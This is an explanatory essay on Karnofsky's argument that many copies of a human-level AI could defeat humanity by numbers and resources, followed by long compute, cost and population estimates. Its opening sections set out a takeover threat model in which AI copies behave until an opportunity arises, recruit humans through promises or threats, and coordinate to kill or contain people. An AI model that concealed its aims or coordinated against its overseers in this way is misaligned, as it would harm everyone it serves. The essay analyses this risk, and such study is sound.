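# Could human-level AI defeat humanity by numbers and resources?

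## What is the argument that AI could defeat humanity by numbers?

A human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning one that can do roughly any intellectual task that a person working remotely at a computer can do, would be software, so people could copy it. If each copy cost little to run, there might soon be as many copies as people, and together they might own as much. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that such a population could defeat humanity without being any smarter than its opponents. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

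### Models, copies and "human level"

Today's AI models consist mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Developers find these numbers through training. They repeatedly run the model on enormous amounts of text and other material, measure how far its output is from what they want, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. One addition or multiplication counts as one FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number used to create a model is its training compute. A computer's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s.

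Once training ends, the developer can run the model. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and processing each token takes computing operations. The total is the model's inference compute, which for any single task is a tiny fraction of the training compute. Karnofsky compares this difference to the one between what Microsoft spent developing Windows and what it costs him to run Windows on his own computer.

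A model's weights are a file, so anyone who has the file can duplicate it. The duplicate immediately has all the original's skills, without the years of upbringing and schooling a human worker needs. One set of weights can also handle many tasks at once, so in this debate a "copy" means one running instance of a model, and the supply of computers limits how many there can be. This matters most when training finishes, because the developer then has both the trained model and the many computers used to train it, which are free for other uses, such as running copies.

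"Human level" is a loose term. Karnofsky's definition covers only work that doesn't require a body. The AI can write code, trade shares, negotiate by email and instruct people who do physical work, but it can't do that work itself. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the AI matches. In the 2022 post he moves from an ordinary remote worker to copies with the skills of scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. A year later, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), he spoke of AIs as capable as the most capable humans. A hundred million average office workers and a hundred million first-rate scientists would be very different opponents. There is some reason to prefer the stronger reading, since a developer can copy its best model as easily as a mediocre one, but that reading assumes a more capable AI.

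Counting AI copies is also awkward because one copy may do more or less work than one person. Researchers usually count human-equivalents instead. One human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one human worker's output on the tasks in question, and the AI population is the number of human-equivalents that a given stock of computers can run at once. Karnofsky takes a similar approach in a footnote. He says that developers might run fewer copies of a bigger model or more copies of a smaller one, and that his claim is about their total output.

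### The argument in five premises

By "defeat" Karnofsky means something literal. Subtle manipulation or a worse-informed public would not count. He means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument comes down to five premises:

1. Someone builds a human-level AI.
2. Running the AI costs far less than creating it, so the computers that trained it can run a great many copies (several hundred million for about a year, on Karnofsky's estimate).
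3. The copies earn money, and the money buys or rents more hardware, which runs more copies.
4. The copies act together against humans.
5. A population with human skills that rivals humanity in size and resources can defeat it.

Some AI copies do paid work that funds more computers, while others research ways to run more copies on existing ones. Karnofsky thinks this could take the population into the billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. The AIs would not need to plot for this to happen, and he expects people to do most of the copying themselves because it is profitable. Along the way, he expects people to give AIs a part in company decisions and perhaps in operating cars, robots and military drones. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave themselves until an opportunity comes, much as a population on the edge of revolt avoids isolated attacks that are bound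 to fail.

To support the last premise, Karnofsky imagines another planet full of highly skilled people who want to bring down human civilization but can reach it only through the internet. They are about as numerous as the people on Earth and multiplying fast. He thinks humanity should worry about them, and that a large set of AIs without bodies would be in the same position. The AIs could make money from research and trading, recruit human allies with promises or threats, and operate robots and military equipment remotely.

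The comparison works well against one common objection, that software can't hurt anybody because it has no hands. It works less well on the question of shutdown, because people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, out of humanity's reach, whereas AIs would run in buildings that humans own and could disconnect. Karnofsky's answer is that a large population would probably find somewhere safe from shutdown. Also, the conclusion that humanity should worry is weaker than the conclusion that AIs could win. Karnofsky infers what he calls a civilization-level problem from a population in the same ballpark as humanity's. That inference is hard to dispute, but he claims more in the title of the post. To show that AIs could defeat humanity, he would need an account of weapons, supplies and fighting, which he offers only as illustration.

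### Ability before motive

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. He doesn't defend this premise, and leaves whether and why it would happen to later essays. If the AIs did coordinate, he adds, a balance of power among companies and governments would give little protection, because the AIs on every side could cooperate with each other.

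Karnofsky has reasons for considering whether AI could defeat humanity before considering whether it would try. He thinks very few things on Earth could end civilization if they tried. Natural disasters seem to him a small threat because civilization has lasted for thousands of years, and it didn't seem very close to collapse during the world wars. But he thinks something with human abilities and superior numbers could end it. Anyone about to create such a thing, he argues, should have to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous, even if nobody yet has a theory of how machines acquire goals. He also expects to talk past people who reject the claim that AI could defeat humanity. He says that if mass unemployment or propaganda were the worst that AI could bring, he would probably still be working on poverty in low-income countries.

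This argument is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it gives little indication of how likely the disaster is. A reader who thinks a coordinated revolt has almost no chance of happening can accept every other premise without being worried.

### The contrast with superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more familiar case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Karnofsky recaps it, Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers". It does research that leads to a far more capable AI, hacks into software across the world, manipulates human psychology, and plans too well for humans to catch it in time. It also develops weapons that are quick and cheap to build and can overpower any army.

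People who doubt that intelligence buys that much have an easy way out. Perhaps the returns to being smarter fall off, or the world is too unpredictable for even a brilliant plan to work. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 2023 interview, said that many people drop out of the discussion at this point, and he regretted how rarely anyone had made the case from sheer numbers. Karnofsky told him that the entire case for extreme concern goes through on the assumption that AI never becomes smarter than a human. He doesn't rule superintelligence out. He finds it uncertain, and thinks that arguing about it can sidetrack people. (He also has a stake in the subject that he disclosed to Wiblin and Harris: his wife is president of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.)

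The two cases overlap more than this suggests, because Bostrom distinguished several forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation.
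- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't do at all.

Bostrom counts a system as a collective superintelligence only if its overall performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A billion well-organised copies of a good scientist might qualify. So although Karnofsky's argument doesn't rely on AIs with superior quality or speed of thought, the population he describes might well be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. But his argument only requires that population to rival humanity in numbers and wealth, not to out-think all of humanity put together.

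Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, partly agree with him. They accept that an AI system can have major consequences without outperforming people in every area, through the scale of its deployment, its access to important operations and institutions' dependence on it. But they deny that this shows moderately capable systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They say an argument for that must give a credible route to a specified permanent outcome and account for safeguards, survivors and the chance of recovery.

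Karnofsky doesn't give an account that complete. An appendix to the Cold Takes post sketches examples of how AIs might acquire property and servers that humans couldn't shut down. His concern rests on the general point about a huge, coordinated population. That will be enough for someone who already believes that numbers and skill decide conflicts, but everyone else can fairly make the Sienickis' demand.

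### Copyable minds before Karnofsky

Karnofsky called his point unoriginal, and its main parts are much older. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson worked out the economics of minds that people can copy. These minds were uploads, computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as the originals would. In his example, a lender offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer, including a new brain and body, and the copy must repay the loan out of its wages. If the copy could do that and still find life worth living, the lawyer may well agree. The same reasoning holds for each further copy, until the pay of contract lawyers falls to the lowest that any such upload will accept. Even a few willing uploads could fill a large part of the profession. The upload population could then grow as fast as people could build and fund the hardware. This is most of Karnofsky's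 premise about earnings and hardware, but Hanson rather welcomed the prospect, because total wealth would rise and in principle almost everyone could gain.

Hanson was not very worried about revolt. He pointed out that most societies contain groups that could plausibly take over by force if they coordinated. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, because some of their best friends are tall and nobody knows who would be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson advised integrating uploads into society and warned against treating them as property. In a footnote, he applied similar reasoning to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. This somewhat weakens Karnofsky's way of shifting the burden of proof, since people already live among groups with the power to do terrible things, and motive and circumstance keep the peace. Still, seizing power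 in one society is easier than defeating all of humanity, and nobody has yet had to integrate a group that can double its numbers by buying computers.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations (uploads) whose members would accept deletion for the sake of the group. Because a copy starts with the values of the mind it came from, an organisation could save one trusted mind, copy it billions of times to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalties drifted.

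*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) extended the reasoning to AIs that don't imitate brains. Sotala noted that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, whereas duplicating a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware. Copies that pooled their earnings could control a large fraction of the world's wealth even if each was poor.

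Kaj Sotala also estimated that one mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by breaking into other people's computers. He assumed that it hacked no better than the best malware of the day, that personal computers had become a hundred times more powerful, and that the mind took 10^13 FLOP/s to run. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million is tens of thousands of times larger, mainly because he starts from the machines that a developer has already assembled for training. On these figures, a lone AI on the run could make far fewer copies of itself than a company could run in its own data centres. Like Karnofsky, Sotala argued that the debate over whether an AI could become superintelligent within hours or weeks distracts from the danger of digital minds that develop over years or decades.

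By 2020, large language models had made a different kind of copyable mind seem achievable. OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do, which suggested that developers might reach human-level AI through training, without scanning a brain. Because such a model could be copied, whoever trained one would in effect have trained a large team that could split up hard problems and share what it learned. If superintelligence comes, it could plausibly first take the form of a group of copies.

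### Two statements from 2026

The heads of two leading AI companies now make similar arguments, though both have more capable machines in mind than Karnofsky did. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks how a national security advisor should respond if 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. These people stand for AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person working remotely can do, and works at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies.

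Amodei writes that a country of AI geniuses would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Like Karnofsky, he assumes that the computers used to train an AI can be reused to run many copies of it, and he separates whether AIs could take over from whether they would want to. But his geniuses combine all of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, so his conclusion is weak evidence that merely human-level AIs could do the same. He thinks the key question is whether the AIs would choose to take over, and he rejects both the view that they could never turn on people and the view that they inevitably will.

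Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. The full quote, in ANI's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026), includes the condition "If we are right", referring to OpenAI's belief that early versions of true superintelligence may be only a couple of years away. According to Outlook Business, Altman acknowledged that such projections could be wrong, and he described systems that would run a major company better than any executive.

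In these reports, Altman doesn't give a unit for intellectual capacity. He could mean a very large number of workers of ordinary ability, as Karnofsky imagines, or a smaller number of much better minds. Checking such a forecast requires choosing a unit first, and the human-equivalent is the obvious candidate.

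## How many copies of a human-level AI could be run?

One division gives the AI population that a stock of computers can support:

**AI population = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s needed per human-equivalent**

If a data centre performs 10^20 FLOP/s and matching one human worker takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the data centre can run the equivalent of 100,000 workers. Both inputs are very uncertain. The available computing power varies greatly depending on whether one counts the computers used for one training run, those of one company, or all those in the world. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a worker differ by many factors of ten.

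### Karnofsky's calculation

In a footnote to the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky assumes that a human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds. At about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year, this is 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million, or one year each for 317 million copies. He puts this at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion.

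The 317 million years is a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how fast the computers do it. If training took a year, the same machines could run 317 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, a common length for a large training run, they could run about 1.2 billion. The copies could keep running even after using as much computing as the training did, for as long as someone paid for the electricity and upkeep.

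Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, written at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used biological quantities, such as the amount of computing a human brain does, to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI. Karnofsky notes that the report was a bounding exercise and did not predict that one enormous training run would produce such an AI, but he treats it as if it did to keep the example simple.

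He also departs from Cotra's central estimates, because he is considering an AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036. His running cost of 10^14 FLOP/s is about a tenth of her central estimate. His training figure of 10^30 FLOP is about ten times her central estimate of the training compute available in 2036. It is also roughly the 30th percentile of what an AI would need under her "short horizon" anchor, which assumes the AI can learn mostly from brief tasks.

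Karnofsky says that Cotra's central values would make the population larger, even though they assume each copy takes ten times as much computing to run. This is because a developer that needs more computing to train the AI can run more copies once training is finished. The median training requirement in Cotra's report was around 10^35 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that much computing would run one copy for about 3 trillion years. If training took only 10^29 FLOP and each copy still took 10^15 FLOP/s, the total would be 3.2 million years. This millionfold difference comes entirely from the training requirement.

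As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of training text, while running it takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token it processes. The compute used to train a model is therefore enough to run it on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, regardless of how many weights it has. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token to run. Its training compute would be enough to process about 900 billion tokens, three times the 300 billion it was trained on.

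Karnofsky's estimate of a huge AI population depends on AIs needing far more experience than people do. A person of thirty has lived for about a billion seconds. If an AI could learn its skills from the same amount of experience, and training still took three times as much computing as running for each second of experience, the computing used to train it would run a single copy for only about 90 years. Current models learn from vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which supports his estimate, but better training methods would weaken that support.

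### What if training takes much less?

Training runs have stayed far below 10^30 FLOP. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released figures on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to an OpenAI proposal for pacing AI development. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, as backslashN pointed out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

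If the compute available is 10^26 FLOP and each copy needs as much compute to run as Karnofsky assumes, his calculation gives 10^12 seconds of running time for a single copy, or about 32,000 years. That is a ten-thousandth of his total. It is equivalent to running about 32,000 copies for a year, enough to staff a large company but far too few to rival humanity.

Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more. Even if they used several times more, the total would still be far short of Karnofsky's.

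Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a human-level AI, 10^14 FLOP/s, comes from a report about brains, but it is consistent with estimates for recent models, so it can reasonably be combined with a training figure from 2026. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models, which probably fall under Kaplan's 10^26, use about 450 billion weights for each token, or about 9 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. If Opus needs about as many, keeping up with one worker takes between 2.5 × 10^13 and 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and Karnofsky's figure is near the middle of that range. This applies only to tasks that the model can do at all.

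So the training figure is the weak part of the example, at least for current models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says outsiders have overestimated how much computing the company uses to train Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. If developers reach human level through better algorithms, the final training run might be fairly small, but the developer could still own many computers.

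### One company's computers

Karnofsky's method gives a good estimate of a developer's capacity only if the developer puts nearly all its computing power into one training run. Companies don't do this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. Josh You said this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips to serve its users and run experiments.

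Epoch AI estimates that by autumn 2025, OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do about 10^15 FLOP/s. About 44% of this capacity, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, went to running models for users, and it performed around 10^25 FLOP a day. At that rate, it would perform 10^26 FLOP every ten days, which is more than it took to train most of the 2026 Claude models. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, this capacity could support about 1.2 million copies around the clock. That is far fewer than 317 million, but about 36 times as many as could run for a year on the compute from a single 10^26 FLOP training run.

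A developer might rent its computers and spend its whole budget on training, leaving no money to run copies. That shortage might not last long, because investors who had paid for a speculative training run would probably pay at least as much again once it had produced an AI that could do skilled work.

Counting only one company's computers may also underestimate the number of copies. If the company's AIs could do any remote job, it could outbid almost every other customer for rented computers, because it would earn more from each one. Rival developers with similar AIs might outbid it for some machines, but those machines would also run human-level AIs. The main obstacle is security, because a government or company that feared theft of the AI's weights might refuse to put them on anyone else's machines.

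### How much computing does it take to match a worker?

The oldest way to estimate this starts with how much computing a human brain does. *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace 2016) collected estimates from about 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. The world's computing hardware then came to at least 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Even with the smallest brain estimate, using all of it to run AIs as efficient as brains would have added fewer than 100 million minds, about 1% of the world's population. The median estimate gives only roughly a hundred to a thousand. Grace compared this to what a company like Facebook could get by spending a few hundred million dollars a year on wages.

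Grace's median now looks much too high. If matching a person took 10^18 FLOP/s, OpenAI's inference computers in 2025 could have done the work of only about a hundred people, yet they were answering billions of messages a day. Epoch AI uses 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. At that rate, the same computers could have done the work of about 100,000 people.

But Epoch AI prefers to count tokens, because they measure the work that AIs actually produce. It reaches its estimate in three steps:

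1. **Tokens produced.** GPT-5 probably took 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so 10^25 FLOP a day would produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens. As a check, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which together with use by other companies' software implies about 20 trillion. Epoch AI settles on a median of 19 trillion.
2. **Tokens per worker.** People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By this measure, GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people. But if GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour's work, then a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the total is only 2.4 to 24 million people.
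3. **Combination.** Putting the two approaches together gives a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The second step matters most. It compares a token with a moment of human thought, and there's no good reason to expect the two to be equivalent. On the software tasks, GPT-5 used roughly 3 to 33 tokens for every token's worth of human thinking. Epoch AI notes that on translation it needs far fewer tokens than a person would. The answer also depends on whether the tokens an AI reads count. caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* quotes a study in which AI agents spent eight hours on research engineering tasks, reading about 29 million tokens and writing about 500,000 on average. If all tokens counted equally, 19 trillion tokens a day would cover only about 640,000 workers. That's probably too low, since reading a token usually costs much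 less than writing one, but it is still within Epoch AI's interval.

The median of 7 million is 60 to 70 times the brain-based figure. Epoch AI gives the ratio as 500, which doesn't match the numbers in its article. Part of the gap arises because the brain method counts brains running around the clock, while the token method counts people working eight hours a day. Adjusting for this raises the brain-based figure to about 350,000 and shrinks the gap to a factor of 20. The brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is very uncertain, so error in it could easily explain the rest.

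Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. The figure covers only tasks that the AI could already do. Human-equivalents may also be an unsound unit, which is a separate problem.

### From thousands to billions

These estimates are for existing models. A human-level AI might be much bigger, in which case each token would take more compute and the same hardware could run fewer copies.

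Suppose that a developer trains a human-level AI in 2030 with 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. Its machines would perform about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Suppose also that matching a person takes 10 words (about 13 tokens) a second, which is a generous allowance for someone's thinking, reading and writing. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a convenient starting point. Outside estimates put its training at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and its running cost at about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The developer in 2030 would be using almost 10,000 times as much training compute, and the population depends on how running costs respond:

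| Assumption about running costs | FLOP/s per human-equivalent | AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 5 × 10^12 | 5 billion |
| Cost per token grows with the square root of training compute | 5 × 10^14 | 50 million |
| Each copy needs as much computing as a brain | 10^15 | 23 million |
| Cost per token grows in proportion to training compute | 4 × 10^16 | 500,000 |

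The last assumption gives even fewer copies if GPT-3 is the starting point, only about 8,000. It's also the hardest to defend, because it would mean that developers used all their extra computing to make models bigger and none to train them on more text. Research on how to train models efficiently suggests splitting the increase about equally between the two, which gives the square-root assumption. The case for flat costs is that GPT-4 cost users no more per token than GPT-3 had at its release, even though it was much more capable. Savings from better algorithms had roughly cancelled out the growth in size.

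The estimates also depend on the choice of human benchmark. If an AI only had to match human typing speed, around 52 words a minute, every token-based population in the table would be more than 11 times larger. This benchmark seems too lenient, since workers don't type most of what they think.

The estimates could also be too high, because an AI may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. An AI that needs ten tokens to do what a person does with one has a capability per token of 0.1, and the population must be multiplied by that number. GPT-5's results on software tasks imply a capability per token of about 0.03 to 0.3. At 0.03, the 5 billion in the table would fall to 150 million and the 50 million to 1.5 million. Developers can get better answers by letting a model think for longer, so the first human-level AI may reach that level only by using a great many tokens.

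No single estimate for 2030 deserves much weight. The flat-cost and square-root assumptions both seem like reasonable starting points, but they produce estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

### Copies, speed and other uses for the chips

A developer can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) gives an example for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In the example, 1,000 specialised chips, each as fast as 100 H100s, could run about 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-weight model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second.

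The faster arrangement produces less than a tenth as many tokens in total. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. When a chip runs many copies together, it can fetch the weights once for all of them. When it runs only a few, each copy gets its tokens sooner, but a larger share of the chip's time goes to fetching. Time spent fetching is also one reason chips running language models do far fewer operations than they theoretically could. Epoch AI assumes they reach 5% to 30% of their maximum.

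Dean projected that in early 2027 the leading company would run about 300,000 copies for its own research, at around 20 times the speed of human thought. He expected about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of the year. Counting by speed alone, that would be 6 million human-equivalents in early 2027 and 50 million by the end of the year.

In this projection, the copies use only 6% of the company's computing. Far more goes to experiments (35% by late 2027), generating training data, and training. Dean keeps the share low because more AI researchers would be of little use without computers to test their ideas on. If the company used all its machines to run copies, it could run about 17 times as many, but it would stop most of the work that improves the AIs. Any estimate that divides all of a company's computing by the needs of one copy therefore gives the maximum the company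 could run, and it may have good reasons to run far fewer.

### The world's AI chips against the world's workers

caseymilkweed offers a simple way to estimate the population that all the world's AI chips could support. On tasks that AI models could already do, about $80 of usage at the prices AI companies charge replaced 13 hours of human work. That is about $6 an hour, or roughly half the price of renting an H100 for an hour. So one H100 could do two hours of expert work every hour. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, on this count, so they could do the work of 8 million people at a time. There are about 1 billion knowledge workers, so even an AI that could do all their tasks would have added only about 1% to their number.

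The stock of chips has grown quickly since then. In April 2025, Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 and 40 million for the end of 2026. These projections start from a higher count for 2024 (8.5 million) because they include more non-Nvidia chips. Dean also expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.1 million for OpenAI.

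With 40 million H100-equivalents, caseymilkweed's method gives 80 million experts working around the clock. Since a person works about eight hours a day, that would match the daily output of 240 million people. Epoch AI's estimate implies about 15 digital workers for each H100-equivalent that OpenAI used for inference, so 40 million H100-equivalents would support about 580 million digital workers. Its 90% interval, scaled the same way, runs from 33 million to 25 billion.

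The two central figures are about 5% and 12% of the world's working-age population. Counted as copies running day and night, they come to between 80 and 190 million, surprisingly close to the 317 million in Karnofsky's example. He imagined one developer reaching that number around 2036, while these figures cover all the AI chips projected for 2026 and assume that every chip runs only copies.

No single company has close to that many chips. Dean expected the leading company to use about 4 million H100-equivalents on average in 2026, enough to run perhaps 8 to 19 million copies around the clock. Running Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies with that year's hardware and models would require roughly all the world's AI chips, most of which are in the data centres of the developer's competitors.

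## Would each copy be cheaper than a human worker?

A company with enough chips for millions of copies still needs a reason to run them. It profits from each extra copy that earns more than it costs, but most employers will hire a person who can do the same job for less.

### Why copies looked cheap

When Karnofsky wrote his post in 2022, developers made AI more capable mainly by training bigger models on more text, so they paid for most of the improvement before anyone used the model. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford gives rough figures for a model like GPT-4 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Such a model has about 10^12 weights, learns from about 10^13 tokens and writes about 1,000 tokens per answer. Leaving out constant factors, training takes 10^12 × 10^13 = 10^25 operations, and one answer takes 10^12 × 10^3 = 10^15. Answering 10 billion questions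 would therefore take about as much computing as training the model.

Running costs rose with each generation, but more slowly than training costs. Because developers usually split extra training compute between a bigger model and more text, ten times as much training compute makes each answer only about three times as expensive. Ord writes that, on this trend, one might expect the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour, so their owners could immediately put them to work at a great profit.

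Karnofsky's figures also imply that a copy would be cheaper than a human worker. Each copy would need only about a tenth of an H100 chip's theoretical computing power, and a tenth of a chip costs less than almost any skilled worker.

### Paying for ability on every task

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and published a chart of its scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts Ord's reading of the chart, which is that the score rose from about 20% to about 80% when the model used 100 times as much computing per question. A later model, o3, could use 10,000 times as much computing as the smallest model in the series. Researchers call this use of extra computing to answer a question inference scaling. A developer trains a model once, but the extra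 reasoning costs money on every task.

Ord considers a model that reaches human level this way, by using 100 times as much computing on each task. The same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies, so Karnofsky's 317 million would become about 3 million. Each copy could also cost up to 100 times as much to run, so one that would have cost $3 an hour might cost $300, more than most people earn. Ord thinks there may be a period when human-level AI exists but people are cheaper. Researchers could use that period to study the AI's safety, and to show world leaders what it can do, before it transforms society.

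A hundredfold increase probably overstates the effect on price, because getting the same improvement from training would also make each answer more expensive. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as using five times as much training compute. Matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would therefore take about 25 times as much training compute, which would make the model about five times bigger and each answer five times more expensive. So reaching human level by thinking longer would cost about 20 times as much per answer as reaching it by training.

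Ord's conclusion also depends on where the extra thinking happens. He distinguishes inference compute used in deployment, when the AI works for its users, from inference compute used to train the next model. In training, a developer can let a model think at great length about a problem and then train a new model to give the same answer with much less thinking. This second step is called distillation, and the developer can repeat the process with the new model.

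DeepMind improved its Go program AlphaGo Zero by training the program's neural network to predict the results of a search. The network quickly suggested promising moves, and the search used the network thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind then ran the search again with the improved network, repeating this cycle over 29 million games. By the end, the network without any search had a rating of 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. With the search, the program's rating was 5,185, far above any human player.

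If the same process works for language models, the developer pays for most of the thinking once, and the finished copies are again cheap to run, much as Karnofsky assumed. Ord says it is not at all clear that the process will work, since it might soon stop producing gains or take years of engineering. The Go results suggest a mixed outcome. Distillation produced a very good player that needed little computation, but adding the computation-heavy search still improved its rating by more than 2,000 points.

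### Greenblatt's 20,000 experts

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked through the expensive case in late 2024 in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He imagined that in about three years, a company would have an AI that matched top human experts at work such as AI research, but cost ten times as much as they did. He estimated how many experts' work it could do:

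1. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute that year, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years.
2. A top expert costs about $300 an hour, so $15 million would pay for 50,000 experts.
3. The AI costs ten times as much, or $3,000 an hour, so the same money runs 5,000 copies.
4. The copies work around the clock, which gives about four AI hours for every hour that a person works. The 5,000 copies therefore do the work of 20,000 people.

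Twenty thousand top experts would still make a formidable research department, and a company might pay ten times the usual price for them because it couldn't hire that many human experts. But Karnofsky's figure is about 16,000 times larger than 20,000.

Spending on compute has grown about as fast as Greenblatt assumed. His projection implies spending of $5.1 million an hour after two years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, or about $4.5 million an hour, on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

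The tenfold price difference is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the AI cost the same as an expert, the same budget would pay for 200,000 human-equivalents. If it cost a hundredth as much, the budget would pay for 20 million. To run Karnofsky's 317 million copies at once, the company would have to cut the price to about five cents an hour.

Greenblatt doubted that the shortage would last. He noted that GPT-4o mini was roughly 100 times cheaper than GPT-4, perhaps about as capable, and trained about a year and a half later. That implies an efficiency gain of about 20-fold a year. He thought gains could be faster once AIs were helping with the research. He also thought there could be room for faster gains because an AI that has only just reached a new level by thinking for a very long time probably wastes compute. If efficiency grew 50-fold a year, 20,000 human-equivalents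 would become a million after one year.

When a reader asked how long the expensive period would last, Greenblatt said that three months or less seemed plausible. This requires much faster progress than the 50-fold a year in his own example. At that rate, the price would take about seven months just to fall from ten times an expert's pay to the same as an expert's pay. He is relying on the new AIs to greatly speed up research on efficiency, which may not happen if there are too few computers for that research.

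### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

Greenblatt based his 20-fold estimate on one pair of models, which he admitted was a striking case. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, gives a broader estimate based on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games. For each score, the researchers found the cheapest model that could reach it at each point in time, counting all the tokens the model used. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year on average.

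In one case, the price fell much faster. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could match that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold drop.

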